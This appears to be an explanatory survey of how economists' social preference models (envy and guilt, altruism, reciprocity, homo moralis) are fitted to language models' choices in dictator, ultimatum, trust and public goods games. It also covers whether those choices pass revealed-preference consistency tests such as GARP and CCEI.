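# Social Preference Models Fitted to Language Model Choices, and Whether They Hold Across Games

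## The games, and what it means to say a model has a preference

Social preferences are the weights a person gives to other people's payoffs, to fairness and to how others have behaved, in addition to their own payoff. Economists measure them with simple games played for money. They record how people split, punish, trust and cooperate, assume a utility function (a formula that scores each outcome for the person choosing), and find the parameter values that make the recorded choices most likely. Since 2023 researchers have done the same with large language models and published estimates of their inequity aversion, altruism and reciprocity. Such an estimate is useful if it describes the model's behavior across games, but otherwise it only summarizes what the model did in one game.

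*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of the difficulty. Four models, including the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, played a set of games with imaginary money. When the prompt asked GPT-4o to divide $100 with a partner who had no say, it gave away $50 in all 100 runs. When the prompt put it in the role of recipient and asked for the smallest offer it would accept, it answered $1 in all 100 runs, which is less than people in that role demand.

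A strong taste for equal outcomes explains the $50, but a player with that taste should refuse $1 when the other side gets $99, since refusing leaves both with nothing. Other values could explain both answers. A player who dislikes being ahead but doesn't mind being behind would give half and also take the dollar. So would a player who values the other person's money as highly as its own, and values each extra dollar to either of them slightly less than the last. Or the model may have no single set of values, and may follow the norm of a fair split when asked to divide money but give the textbook answer, that a dollar beats nothing, when asked whether to accept an offer. Researchers use several games because the first two explanations make predictions about a third game and the last one doesn't.

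### Five games for $100

In the **dictator game**, one player decides how much of $100 to give to another, who has no say. A player who cares only about their own money keeps it all, so researchers take a gift as a sign of generosity. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) more cautiously takes it as a sign of something other than self-interest. People typically give 20 to 30 percent, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

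In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer offers a split of the $100 and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If both players want only money, the responder accepts any positive offer and the proposer, expecting this, offers $1. Human proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and human responders often reject offers far below that. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes rejection as costly punishment, because the responder gives up money to take money from the proposer. Offers are harder to interpret than rejections, because a $40 offer may come from generosity or from fear of rejection.

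In the **trust game**, the first player can send any part of $100 to a second player. The money sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends everything and gets half of the tripled sum back, each ends with $150. The amount sent measures trust, though generosity and a taste for risk also raise it. The amount returned measures reciprocity, since the second player gains nothing by returning money.

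In a **public goods game**, four players each start with $100 and decide separately how much to put into a common pool. The pool doubles and the players share it equally, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, including the contributor. If all four contribute everything, each ends with $200, but a player who keeps the money while the other three contribute everything ends with $250. Researchers use the contribution to measure willingness to cooperate.

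In the **sequential prisoner's dilemma**, two players each have $100 to keep or pass, and any money passed doubles on its way to the other player. If both pass, each ends with $200; if both keep, each ends with $100; if only one passes, that player ends with nothing and the other with $300. One player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing, so the second mover can respond to what the first did without having to guess. Passing after a pass and keeping after a keep doesn't by itself prove reciprocity, because a player who simply dislikes unequal outcomes would do the same.

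A model can match people on one of these measures and still differ in whatever produces the choice. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared recent models with human results over repeated rounds of a public goods game. In the first round eight of the eleven models with complete data contributed about what people do. By the last round none did. Human contributions tend to fall as the game goes on, but seven of the eleven models ended higher than they began, three ended exactly where they started and only one declined. A simple simulated player built to contribute when others contribute did reproduce the human path in the same setting, falling from 48 percent of its money to 7. A first-round figure alone would have hidden all of this. (In the ultimatum game the same comparison found one model in twelve whose offers matched the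 human average of 40 percent.)

### A preference as a summary of choices

Revealed preference, an idea Paul Samuelson introduced to economics in 1938, gives one meaning to the claim that a language model prefers something. It was not designed for machines but suits them fairly well. A person who takes A when B was available has revealed a preference for A over B. If a record of such choices never runs in a circle (A over B, B over C, then C over A), some utility function reproduces all of it. An economist can then describe the person as if that function guided them, without claiming anything about what they felt.

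Researchers can fit a social preference model to GPT-4o's choices without settling whether GPT-4o feels guilty about having more than its partner. In the best-known formula, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, "guilt" and "envy" are names for two coefficients. Likewise, "the model accepts $1" is shorthand for a number in its output.

How much a choice reveals about a player's motives depends on the alternatives. In the plain dictator game, each dollar given up is a dollar received, so a player who wants the largest total has no reason to favor any split, and the game cannot detect that motive. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version in which each dollar given up becomes $4 for the other player. In this version, a selfish player gives nothing, a player who wants equality gives up $20 (leaving both with $80), and a player who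 wants the largest total gives up all $100. Changing the price of giving separates these three motives, which is the main reason for collecting many choices at different prices.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) raises a serious objection to this approach. It argues that a psychological label needs evidence that the attribute exists in the system and causes the score, and it uses the term "measurement phantom" for a regularity in model output that researchers mistake for a psychological trait. Revealed preference makes no claim about feelings, so that part of the objection doesn't apply to it, but the part about reliability does. Lin cites work on moral dilemmas in which relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. An economist would have to conclude that such a model either chooses inconsistently or has preferences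 about labels, and neither is much use for predicting how it will split money.

Language models have also been trained on text about these games. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, point out that the training data include most published social science, and warn that a model may repeat a memorized result and so make a brittle simulation look robust. They use models as stand-ins for people, whereas a social-preference profile is meant to describe the model itself. Some prompts make the game easy to recognize. Those in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) open by naming it, for example as a standard trust-game experiment. A memorized answer still counts as a choice under revealed preference, but it gives little reason to expect the same motive in an unfamiliar game.

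### How a model plays

The researcher writes the rules into a prompt. In the dictator game of Wang and colleagues, a standing instruction tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. A greeting proposes a game, and the next message explains that the model has a partner and must divide $100. That message gives an example (keep $60, give $40) and asks for one number between double brackets so that a program can read it.

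The money is hypothetical, but Wang and colleagues still advise putting the usual payment rule in the prompt to keep results comparable with human experiments. They suspect that removing it would change little. Of the twelve published studies they reviewed, four described an imaginary payment, six didn't, and two described one only for some tasks.

Researchers have measured a model's preferences as the ultimatum responder in two ways. Wang and colleagues asked for the minimum acceptable offer, a single number that implies the model would accept anything at or above it and reject anything below. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) instead presented every offer from $0 to $10 out of a $10 stake and recorded whether the model accepted. The smaller models in that study accepted fair and unfair offers at the same rate. Asking for a minimum would have missed this, because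 the answer is a threshold even if the model's choices don't follow one.

Researchers send the same prompt many times, normally starting each trial from an empty conversation. A model's reply depends on everything in its context window (the text it can take into account at that moment), so an earlier answer left there can influence the next one (*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, 2024). Wang and colleagues repeated the prompt until they had 100 valid answers per role, discarding refusals and unreadable replies. They recommend reporting how many replies a study discards.

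Why would the same prompt give different answers at all? A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a raw score z for every candidate token, and a sampling step turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the decoding temperature, which the researcher sets. Suppose the model can give only two answers, $50 and $40, each a single token, and $50 scores two points higher. At T = 1 the model answers $50 about 88 percent of the time. At T = 0.5 the share rises to 98 percent, and at T = 2 it drops to 73 percent. The average gift falls from $48.80 at T = 1 to $47.30 at T = 2, although the model has not changed. As T approaches zero, the model should in principle always give the top-scoring answer, but small numerical differences between machines can still change the output.

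Developers recommended different default temperatures for the models that Wang and colleagues tested: 1 for GPT-4o, 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. An experiment that runs every model "at default" therefore uses four different temperatures. Decoding temperature is easy to confuse with choice noise, written λ, which has a similar-looking formula in the statistics of choice. Researchers set the temperature, which acts on tokens, before the experiment. They estimate choice noise afterwards from how closely the choices follow a fitted utility function.

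### Why 1,000 samples are not 1,000 subjects

The spread of 1,000 answers from one model reflects the sampling step under one prompt and one temperature, whereas the spread of answers in a human experiment reflects differences between people. A larger human sample gives a better estimate of the population it comes from. Lin explains that separate runs of a model may be independent draws from its output distribution, but they share the same parameters and training history, so treating them as independent participants produces confidence intervals that are too narrow.

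Sometimes the answers hardly vary. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a price rise was fair, under 24 combinations of price and assigned political view, with 100 answers for each at temperature 1. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same. GPT-4o's 100 gifts were also identical, at $50 each. If some other answer had more than about a 3 percent chance under that prompt, it would very probably have appeared in 100 runs. These runs are not evidence of what GPT-4o would give if the prompt had called the partner a colleague.

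More samples don't fix a mismatch between a model and people either. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) works through a case where the true human average is 0.4 and the model's average is 0.6. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include 0.4. From about 18 answers on, it excludes 0.4 and narrows around 0.6. The paper also estimates how many real respondents a model can replace. On opinion questions, GPT-4o did best of eight models and could replace about 58 people. On school mathematics questions, the models could replace about 20 or fewer. These estimates apply to surveys, not dictator games, but the interval can narrow around the wrong number with any kind of answer.

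*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends counting statistically independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions or model runs treated as clusters. For a social-preference profile, the natural units are probably different games, payoffs and wordings of the same rules, with repeated samples used only to estimate the model's answer within each one. A claim about language models in general needs many models, and even those are not fully independent of one another.

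Describing GPT-4o's $50 and its $1 with one set of parameters therefore raises three questions. Does any utility function fit the model's choices, or do the choices form cycles? If one does, what are its values for envy, guilt, altruism and reciprocity, and do the data determine them? Would parameters fitted to GPT-4o's giving also predict what it sends in a trust game, and would refitting at another temperature or with reworded rules give the same values?

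## The utility functions and what each predicts

Economists have several formulas for how people weigh money for themselves against money for someone else. In the versions below, x is the chooser's payoff in dollars, y is the other player's payoff, and U is the utility of the pair. The chooser takes the option with the highest U. Real choices don't always follow this rule, so fitting methods add random noise to U. A player who cares only about their own money has U = x.

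### Envy and guilt

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, started from the idea that some people dislike unequal outcomes and will pay to avoid them. For two players, their formula is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The expression max(y − x, 0) is the other player's lead, or zero if the other player isn't ahead. The envy parameter α is the utility the chooser loses for each dollar the other player is ahead, and the guilt parameter β is the utility the chooser loses for each dollar the chooser is ahead. A player with α = 0.5 who gets $40 while the other gets $60 has a utility of 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30, and would prefer $35 each. In a group of n players, the chooser compares itself with each of the others, and the formula divides both penalties by n − 1. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) fitted the two-player version to language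 models' play in the ultimatum game.

A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, they would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead. Fehr and Schmidt thought this implausible, so they kept β below 1, but they set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind would be willing to give up $1 to take $1.25 away from the player who is ahead.

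They also assumed that β is at least zero and never larger than α, because people in earlier experiments minded being behind more than being ahead. That ordering may not always hold. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people choose repeatedly between two random pairs of payoffs and found that they minded being ahead more.

### What the formula implies in four games

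Suppose a dictator with $100 gives g dollars, so that x = 100 − g and y = g. While g is below 50 the dictator is ahead by 100 − 2g, and

U = 100 − g − β(100 − 2g) = 100(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Each dollar the dictator gives changes U by 2β − 1, because it costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap by two. The dictator therefore gives nothing if β is below 0.5 and gives until the split is even if β is above 0.5. Beyond $50 the dictator falls behind, and each further dollar lowers U by 1 + 2α, so nobody with these preferences gives more than half.

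Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment in which about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, about 20 percent gave half, and the other 60 percent gave something in between. To account for these intermediate amounts, they propose a guilt penalty that grows faster than the gap. A dictator can then stop at $30, but the formula needs an extra parameter to describe the curve.

In the ultimatum game, let the responder's offer be a share s of the pot. Below half, the responder is behind by (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) and rejecting is worth zero, so the responder accepts if s + 2αs is at least α, which rearranges to

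s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

A responder with α = 1/3 therefore rejects offers below 20 percent. The threshold is 30 percent for α = 0.75 and 44 percent for α = 4, and it approaches 50 percent as α grows. These responders also accept any offer above half, since guilt takes away less than a dollar for each dollar they are ahead. In GPT-4o's two answers from the previous section, the $50 gift implies a β of at least 0.5 and the $1 minimum implies an α of about 0.01. Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that guilt never exceeds envy would exclude that pair of values.

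A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half regardless of the responder, and anyone with a lower β offers as little as they think the responder will accept. To match the ultimatum results, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population in which 30 percent of people have α = 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1 and 10 percent have 4. Against that population, a selfish proposer earns the most by offering a third of the money.

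In the trust game, if the first player sends t of their $100 and the trustee (the second player) returns R, the trustee ends with 3t − R and the first player with 100 − t + R. As in the dictator game, each dollar returned costs the trustee $1 and narrows the gap between them by $2. So a trustee with β below 0.5 returns nothing, and one with β above 0.5 returns money until the two have equal amounts, at R = 2t − 50. The second trustee returns $150 if t is $100, $70 if t is $60, and nothing if t is $25 or less, because the trustee is then not ahead. The share this trustee returns rises with the amount sent, even though the utility function has no term for reciprocity.

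The last of the four is a public goods game with two players, each with $100. Each dollar in the pool pays each player m dollars, where m is between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the partner contributes h. A player who contributes less than h is ahead by the difference. One more dollar costs that player 1 − m but reduces their lead by a dollar, which is worth β to them. If β is at least 1 − m, they match their partner. They don't contribute more than h, because each further dollar would cost 1 − m and put them behind. If β is below 1 − m, they contribute nothing, whatever h is.

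The threshold for guilt therefore changes from game to game. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a second mover who has just received a pass can keep, for $300 while the other player gets nothing, or pass, for $200 each. Keeping is worth 300 − 300β and passing is worth 200, so the player passes if β is above one third. A player with β = 0.4 would keep everything as a dictator, return nothing as a trustee, pass in the prisoner's dilemma and match a partner's contribution when m is 0.7. A single value of β accounts for all four choices, though they could look inconsistent.

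### One player in four games

For a hypothetical player with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the table compares the utility of the player's choice with that of the purely selfish choice.

| Situation | What the player does | Utility | Utility of the selfish choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator with $100 | Gives $50 | 50 | 40 (gives nothing) |
| Responder with an offer of $20 out of $100 | Rejects | 0 | −10 (accepts) |
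| Trustee holding $300 after the first player sent $100 | Returns $150 | 150 | 120 (returns nothing) |
| Public goods game, m = 0.7, partner contributes $100 | Contributes $100 | 140 | 110 (contributes nothing) |

The two numbers also determine choices beyond these four. The player's minimum acceptable offer is $25. If the partner in the public goods game contributes $35, the player contributes $35, and if the partner contributes nothing, so does the player. In the four-player public goods game of the previous section, where each dollar returns 50 cents to everyone, the player contributes everything if the other three do. If one of those three contributes nothing while the other two contribute everything, the player's best contribution is zero, because guilt toward two people no longer outweighs the cost of contributing plus envy of the third.

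A gift of $30, or a willingness to accept $20, would count against this pair of numbers, allowing for some noise. A $50 gift shows only that β is at least 0.5, and the matching contribution shows only that it is at least 0.3. Of these answers, only the minimum acceptable offer gives an exact value for a parameter, α. The player's β is greater than its α, which violates Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that it is not, but none of the derivations relied on that assumption.

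Fehr and Schmidt proposed estimating each person's parameters in one experiment and checking whether they fit the same person's behavior in others. In 1999 they could only check a whole population, by testing whether the distribution of parameters that fitted ultimatum games roughly agreed with results in other experiments.

### Weights that depend on who is ahead

In the ultimatum game, the only way to hurt the proposer also reduces inequality, and the responder has a reason to do it only after a stingy offer. A rejection could therefore come from dislike of the gap or from resentment. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, published in 2002, designed 29 games to pull such motives apart. With slightly simplified notation, their formula for two players is

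U = (1 − ρ + θq)x + (ρ − θq)y when the chooser is ahead

U = (1 − σ + θq)x + (σ − θq)y when the chooser is behind

Here ρ is the weight on the other player's money when the chooser is ahead, and σ is the weight when the chooser is behind. The variable q is 1 if the other player has misbehaved and 0 if not, and θ is how far the weight falls after misbehavior. The original sets q to −1 and adds the term, which is equivalent. The researcher has to decide what counts as misbehavior. Charness and Rabin counted moves that put self-interest ahead of the joint good.

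With q = 0, this formula includes the envy and guilt formula as a special case. When the chooser is ahead, x − β(x − y) equals (1 − β)x + βy, so ρ is β. When the chooser is behind, x − α(y − x) equals (1 + α)x − αy, so σ is −α. Every threshold derived above carries over with those substitutions. But σ can also be positive, in which case the player is glad when someone richer gets more. Charness and Rabin use the term social-welfare preferences only when both weights are positive and ρ is at least as large as σ. If both weights are negative, the player is competitive and wants to be as far ahead as possible.

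The estimates for people, pooled over 903 choices, were about 0.42 for ρ and 0.02 for σ, and the weight on the other player's payoff fell by about 0.11 if that player had misbehaved. People cared a lot about someone poorer than themselves and hardly at all about someone richer. Many people give in the dictator game, but a player with ρ = 0.42 would give nothing, since the threshold is 0.5. This mismatch arises because one set of numbers is used to describe people who differ.

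The reciprocity term can produce rejections without any envy. If a stingy offer counts as misbehavior, the weight on the proposer's money drops from 0.02 to about −0.09, and the responder rejects offers below about 7 percent of the pot. If a random device makes the same offer, nobody has misbehaved and the responder accepts. An envious responder without a reciprocity term would give the same answer both times. In an experiment by Sally Blount (1995) that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, some people rejected unequal offers even from a random device, but the minimum they would accept was significantly higher when a person had chosen the offer. Fehr and Schmidt concede that α differs between the two conditions, but argue that it should be constant across games in which a person makes the offer, where it represents both envy and reciprocity.

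### The price of giving

James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) varied the price of giving. In some of their dictator games a dollar given up became four dollars for the other player, and in others it became 33 cents. They fitted a constant-elasticity formula, which economists otherwise use for how a shopper trades one good against another:

U = [(1 − w)x^r + w · y^r]^(1/r)

The altruism weight w is the share of concern that goes to the other player's money. The exponent r, which is at most 1, sets how the chooser trades equality against the total. At r = 1 only the weighted sum matters, and the chooser puts money wherever it goes furthest. As r becomes very negative, U approaches the smaller of the two payoffs, and the chooser equalizes them. If each dollar the other player receives costs the dictator p dollars, the best split satisfies

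x / y = [p(1 − w) / w]^(1 / (1 − r))

The review *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reports Andreoni and Miller's finding that about 23 percent of dictators were perfectly selfish, 14 percent equalized payoffs, and 6 percent gave only when giving raised the total payoff. The remaining 57 percent fell into three groups, each with its own fitted values of w and r.

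| Group | w | r | Gives up when $1 becomes $1 | Gives up when $1 becomes $4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly selfish | 0.24 | 0.62 | $5 | $32 |
| Weakly Rawlsian | 0.35 | −0.35 | $38 | $30 |
| Weakly utilitarian | 0.42 | 0.67 | $28 | $87 |

The Rawlsian group is named after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how its worst-off members fare. This group gives up less when giving is cheap, because a smaller gift already leaves the other player well off. When each dollar given up becomes four for the other player, the group gives up about as much as the weakly selfish group, which gives almost nothing at the ordinary price.

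The formula can predict a $38 gift, which the linear version of envy and guilt cannot. But the formula never predicts a rejected offer, because any split that gives both players money, however unequal, has a higher U than one that leaves both with nothing.

Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2015) estimated the same kind of function for Yale law students. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, object that when choosers have their own money at stake, separating self-interest from fairness requires strong assumptions about the shape of the function. They instead had subjects divide money between two other people. That design cannot measure how much choosers value their own payoff, which is half of what a social-preference profile needs.

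### The social value orientation angle

Psychologists often summarize the same trade-off with one angle. The chooser picks among pairs of payoffs that lie on or near a circle centered on $50 for each player. The researcher averages what the chooser took and what it gave, and computes

φ = arctan[(average y − 50) / (average x − 50)]

The utility function is U = x cos φ + y sin φ, where x is the chooser's payoff and y is the other player's. The weights stay the same whether the chooser is ahead or behind. A selfish chooser maximizes x and ignores y, which gives an angle φ of 0°. Equal concern for both payoffs gives 45°. A chooser who gives up some of its own payoff to leave the other player with less has a negative angle.

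Because the angle is a single number, it combines motives that the other formulas separate. The 45° point on the circle has the largest total payoff, and its payoffs are also equal, so a chooser who wants the largest total and one who wants equality both pick it and get the same score. They would choose differently if an unequal option offered a larger total.

### Choosing as if everyone did the same

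Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) proposed a different motive. Their *homo moralis* gives some weight to what would happen if the other player made the same choice, an idea they took from Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act as one could want everyone to act. As Capraro and colleagues present it, the formula is

U = (1 − κ) · π(a, b) + κ · π(a, a)

where π(a, b) is the money a player gets from choosing a when the partner chooses b, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. At κ = 0 the player is selfish. At κ = 1 the player ignores what the partner actually does.

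In a prisoner's dilemma where both players move at once, passing instead of keeping costs a player $100 whatever the partner does, but if both pass, each is $100 better off than if both keep. The player passes if κ is above 0.5, even against a partner who is certain to keep. In the two-player public goods game, the player contributes everything if κ is above (1 − m)/m, which is 0.43 when m = 0.7, whatever the partner contributes. A player with envy and guilt passes or contributes only to match what they expect the partner to do.

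The dictator game has two different roles, so the formula needs an extra step. If a player was equally likely to be the dictator or the recipient, and κ applies to a rule covering both roles, U reduces to x + κy (up to a constant factor), which is altruism with a fixed weight. The player then gives nothing for any κ below 1 if the recipient gets one dollar for each dollar given, and gives everything once κ exceeds 0.25 if the recipient gets four.

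An altruist with a fixed weight of κ would also behave exactly like *homo moralis* in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, because each player's choice adds the same amount to the payoffs whatever the partner does. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a game in which the effect of one player's choice depends on the other's. Suppose a project pays each player $100, but only if both put in $40. An altruist who knows the partner won't pay has no reason to pay, since the money would help nobody, but a *homo moralis* with κ above 0.4 pays anyway.

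### A gift that widens the gap

Charness and Rabin offered their subjects a choice between 400 units of money for each player and a split of 375 for the chooser and 750 for the other player. The unequal option costs the chooser 25 and gives the other player 350 more. No positive value of α can explain choosing it, since the chooser loses money and ends up far behind the other player, which is a reason for envy. Yet 48 percent of the subjects in Barcelona and 50 percent of those in Berkeley chose it.

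Reciprocity affects the same choice. In one version, the other player had turned down 550 each to let the chooser decide. The share of choosers making the sacrifice then fell to 7 percent in Barcelona and 18 percent in Berkeley. In other versions, the other player had given up a large sum to let the chooser decide, and 38 to 39 percent of choosers made the sacrifice, no more than when the other player had done nothing. Charness and Rabin concluded that people withdraw goodwill after selfish behavior but add little after generous behavior.

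Charness and Rabin also offered 36 people a choice between taking 200 while the other player got 800 and leaving both with nothing. All of them took the 200. Under the distribution of α that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 70 percent should have chosen nothing. Even when the first mover had acted selfishly, only 9 to 12 percent did, far fewer than the ultimatum results would suggest. Charness and Rabin therefore present the result as limited evidence about why people reject offers.

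The next table compares the formulas on the costly gift and on two other choices. The public goods column uses m = 0.7.

| Formula | Takes 375 and gives 750, over 400 each | Rejects $10 out of $100 | Contributes when the partner contributes nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own money only | No | No | No |
| Envy and guilt | Never | If α > 0.125 | Never |
| Weights ahead and behind, no misbehavior | If σ > 0.07 | If σ < −0.125 | If σ > 0.3 |
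| Constant elasticity | Yes, unless w is tiny or r very negative | Never | Something, if w > 0.3 |
| Social value orientation | If φ > 4° | If φ < −6° | If φ > 23° |
| *Homo moralis* (κ below 1) | If κ > 0.07 | Never | If κ > 0.43 |

No row allows the same player to both make the costly gift and reject the $10 offer. A player who puts enough weight on a richer person's money to hand over 350 won't also pay to destroy $90 of it. The reciprocity term removes the conflict, because σ can be positive toward a stranger while σ − θ is below −0.125 toward someone who has just made a mean offer. If a language model did both, a researcher using a formula without that term would have to conclude that the model has no stable preferences.

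### What the formulas leave out

Apart from the reciprocity term, all of these formulas depend only on who ends up with how much money. Capraro and colleagues review several experiments that no such formula can describe. In one by John List (2007), dictators had $10 and could give up to $5 to recipients, who had $5. About 70 percent gave something, and many gave $2.50. List then added the option of taking $1 from the recipient. Only 20 percent took it, but the cluster at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice became giving nothing. Giving $2.50 and giving nothing led to the same payoffs in both versions, so a function of payoffs must rank them the same way in both.

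Wording has similar effects. Responders in one ultimatum experiment were more likely to turn down an offer when the option read "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it read "reducing the proposer's payoff". People choosing between an equal split and a larger total moved toward whichever option had the more flattering label. Capraro and colleagues argue that economists need language-based preferences, in which utility depends on how the instructions describe the options as well as on what they pay. One simpler proposal they discuss, by Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013), adds a norm to the chooser's liking for money:

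U = v(x) + γN(a)

Here v(x) is the value of the chooser's own money, N(a) is how socially appropriate people judge action a to be, and γ is how much the chooser cares about social appropriateness. Krupka and Weber measured N by paying people to guess how others would rate each action. This model could fit GPT-4o's even split and its $1 minimum if people judge both to be appropriate. However, N has to be measured again for each new game and wording, so a fitted γ can't be used to predict choices in an unfamiliar game until someone has collected new ratings.

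There is also evidence that people don't fit one set of payoff weights. Capraro and colleagues describe a large experiment by Jonathan Chapman and colleagues (2018) in which eight standard measures of concern for others fell into three almost unrelated clusters: altruism, punishment and inequity aversion. If the same few weights drove all three behaviors, the clusters would be correlated.

A utility function that omits a motive usually still fits well. Stanley and colleagues point out that if a formula has no term for altruism, concern for others gets counted as inequality aversion instead. Adding a term ay to the envy and guilt formula means that the player values each of the other's dollars at a. In the ordinary dictator game, each dollar given, up to an equal split, then changes U by −1 + a + 2β. A player with a = 0.3 and β = 0.4 gives half, and so does a player with no altruism and β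 = 0.55. Researchers who fit only envy and guilt would estimate the same β for both. If each dollar given became four dollars, the change would be −1 + 4a + 5β, which is 2.2 for the first player and 1.75 for the second. Both would still give until the payoffs were equal, so only a choice that let them give more and end up with less than the other player could show the difference.

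## Whether a model's choices fit any utility function

Every formula in the previous section assumes that the player maximizes a utility function. Fitting one to choices that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, still produces values for envy or altruism, because the procedure returns the best-fitting parameters even when the fit is poor. Economists therefore check choices for cycles before fitting a formula. The check covers every utility function at once, so they don't have to assume beforehand whether the player cares about equality, the total payoff or only its own.

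### Two rounds that contradict each other

Suppose a player divides 100 points between itself and another player in each of two rounds. In round 1, each point it keeps is worth $1 to itself, and each point it passes is worth $2 to the other player. In round 2, a kept point is worth $2 and a passed point is worth $1. The player keeps 80 points in round 1, so it gets $80 and the other player gets $40. It keeps 20 points in round 2, so it gets $40 and the other player gets $80.

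If more money for either player is better, these choices conflict. In round 1 the player could have kept $40 and left the other player $120, which is better than its choice in round 2. In round 2 it could have kept $80 and left the other player $60, which is better than its choice in round 1.

A player directly reveals a preference for the outcome it chooses over any other it could have afforded in that round, and the preference is strict if the other outcome would have cost less than the player's budget. Preferences also pass along a chain, so A over B and B over C reveal A over C. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) says that a player who reveals a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain, must not also directly reveal a strict preference for B over A. In the example, each round's chosen outcome would have cost 80 points in the other round, leaving points over,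 so the player reveals a strict preference for each outcome over the other and violates GARP.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and increasing utility function explains all of them. The theorem turns the search for that function into a list of inequalities. Each round t gets a utility u_t and a positive number k_t, the value of one more point in that round, and for every pair of rounds s and t

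u_s ≤ u_t + k_t · (cost of choice s in round t − 100)

In the example, u₂ ≤ u₁ − 20k₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 20k₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −20(k₁ + k₂), which is impossible because k₁ and k₂ must be positive. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) stresses that the theorem holds in both directions, so once a set of choices passes the test, no further test of the same choices can show that they don't maximize some utility function.

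Few people pass perfectly, so researchers report the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how bad the violations are. They count a preference as revealed only if the rejected outcome would have cost no more than a fraction e of the budget, and the CCEI is the largest e that leaves no contradictions. Both outcomes in the example cost 80 of 100 points in the other round, so the CCEI is 0.80. If the player had kept only 10 points in round 2, that outcome ($20 and $90) would have cost 65 points in round 1, but the CCEI would still be 0.80, because a contradiction needs both comparisons and an e below 0.80 removes one of them.

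Andrews points out a small flaw in the index, which can equal 1 even when GARP fails if one of the comparisons holds with exact equality. Drawing prices at random makes such an equality practically impossible, as long as each choice depends only on that round's prices.

### Budget choices by language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two options with random prices. In the social version, the options were its own payoff and that of a randomly matched person. The other versions paired two risky assets, money now with money in a month, and meat with tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times at a decoding temperature of 0 and gave the same tasks to 347 people.

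In the social version the average CCEI was 0.997 for GPT-3.5 and 0.967 for people, and 81 of the 100 runs had no violations. The scores were as high in the other three versions. Two small changes in presentation lowered GPT-3.5's scores. The social score dropped to 0.698 when Chen and colleagues gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which left the budgets the same. It dropped to 0.871 when they listed 11 possible divisions and asked for the best one. People's scores also fell, but by less. Chen and colleagues did not estimate preferences under either change because they could no longer be confident that a utility function described the choices.

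Wang and colleagues repeated the risk and social versions in 2025 with four newer models, each at its default temperature. They presented the rounds one at a time and kept earlier rounds in the conversation. One variation put all 25 rounds into one prompt, and another replaced the free answer with a choice of 21 listed divisions. The table shows the average social scores.

| Model | One round at a time | All rounds in one prompt | Listed divisions |
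| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-2024-11-20 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

Wang and colleagues report that averages in comparable human studies range from 0.860 to 0.967, so all four models match or beat people in the first column. Unlike GPT-3.5, the two large models also keep their scores when the format changes. The two small models still lose a good deal. Assigning the models a gender, an age or an occupation did not significantly change any score.

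In all of these formats, a model's earlier answers stay in its context while it gives the later ones, so the scores measure consistency within one conversation. A social-preference profile would also have to hold across conversations, which the CCEI of a single run does not measure.

### What a score near 1 rules out

A test is informative only if a player could fail it. In the two-round example, a player who picks at random contradicts itself only by keeping more than two thirds of the points in round 1 and less than one third in round 2, which happens one time in nine. With 25 rounds there are 300 pairs of rounds to compare, and when Chen and colleagues simulated random players on their budgets, 99.9 percent violated GARP at least once. The models in these experiments were clearly not picking at random.

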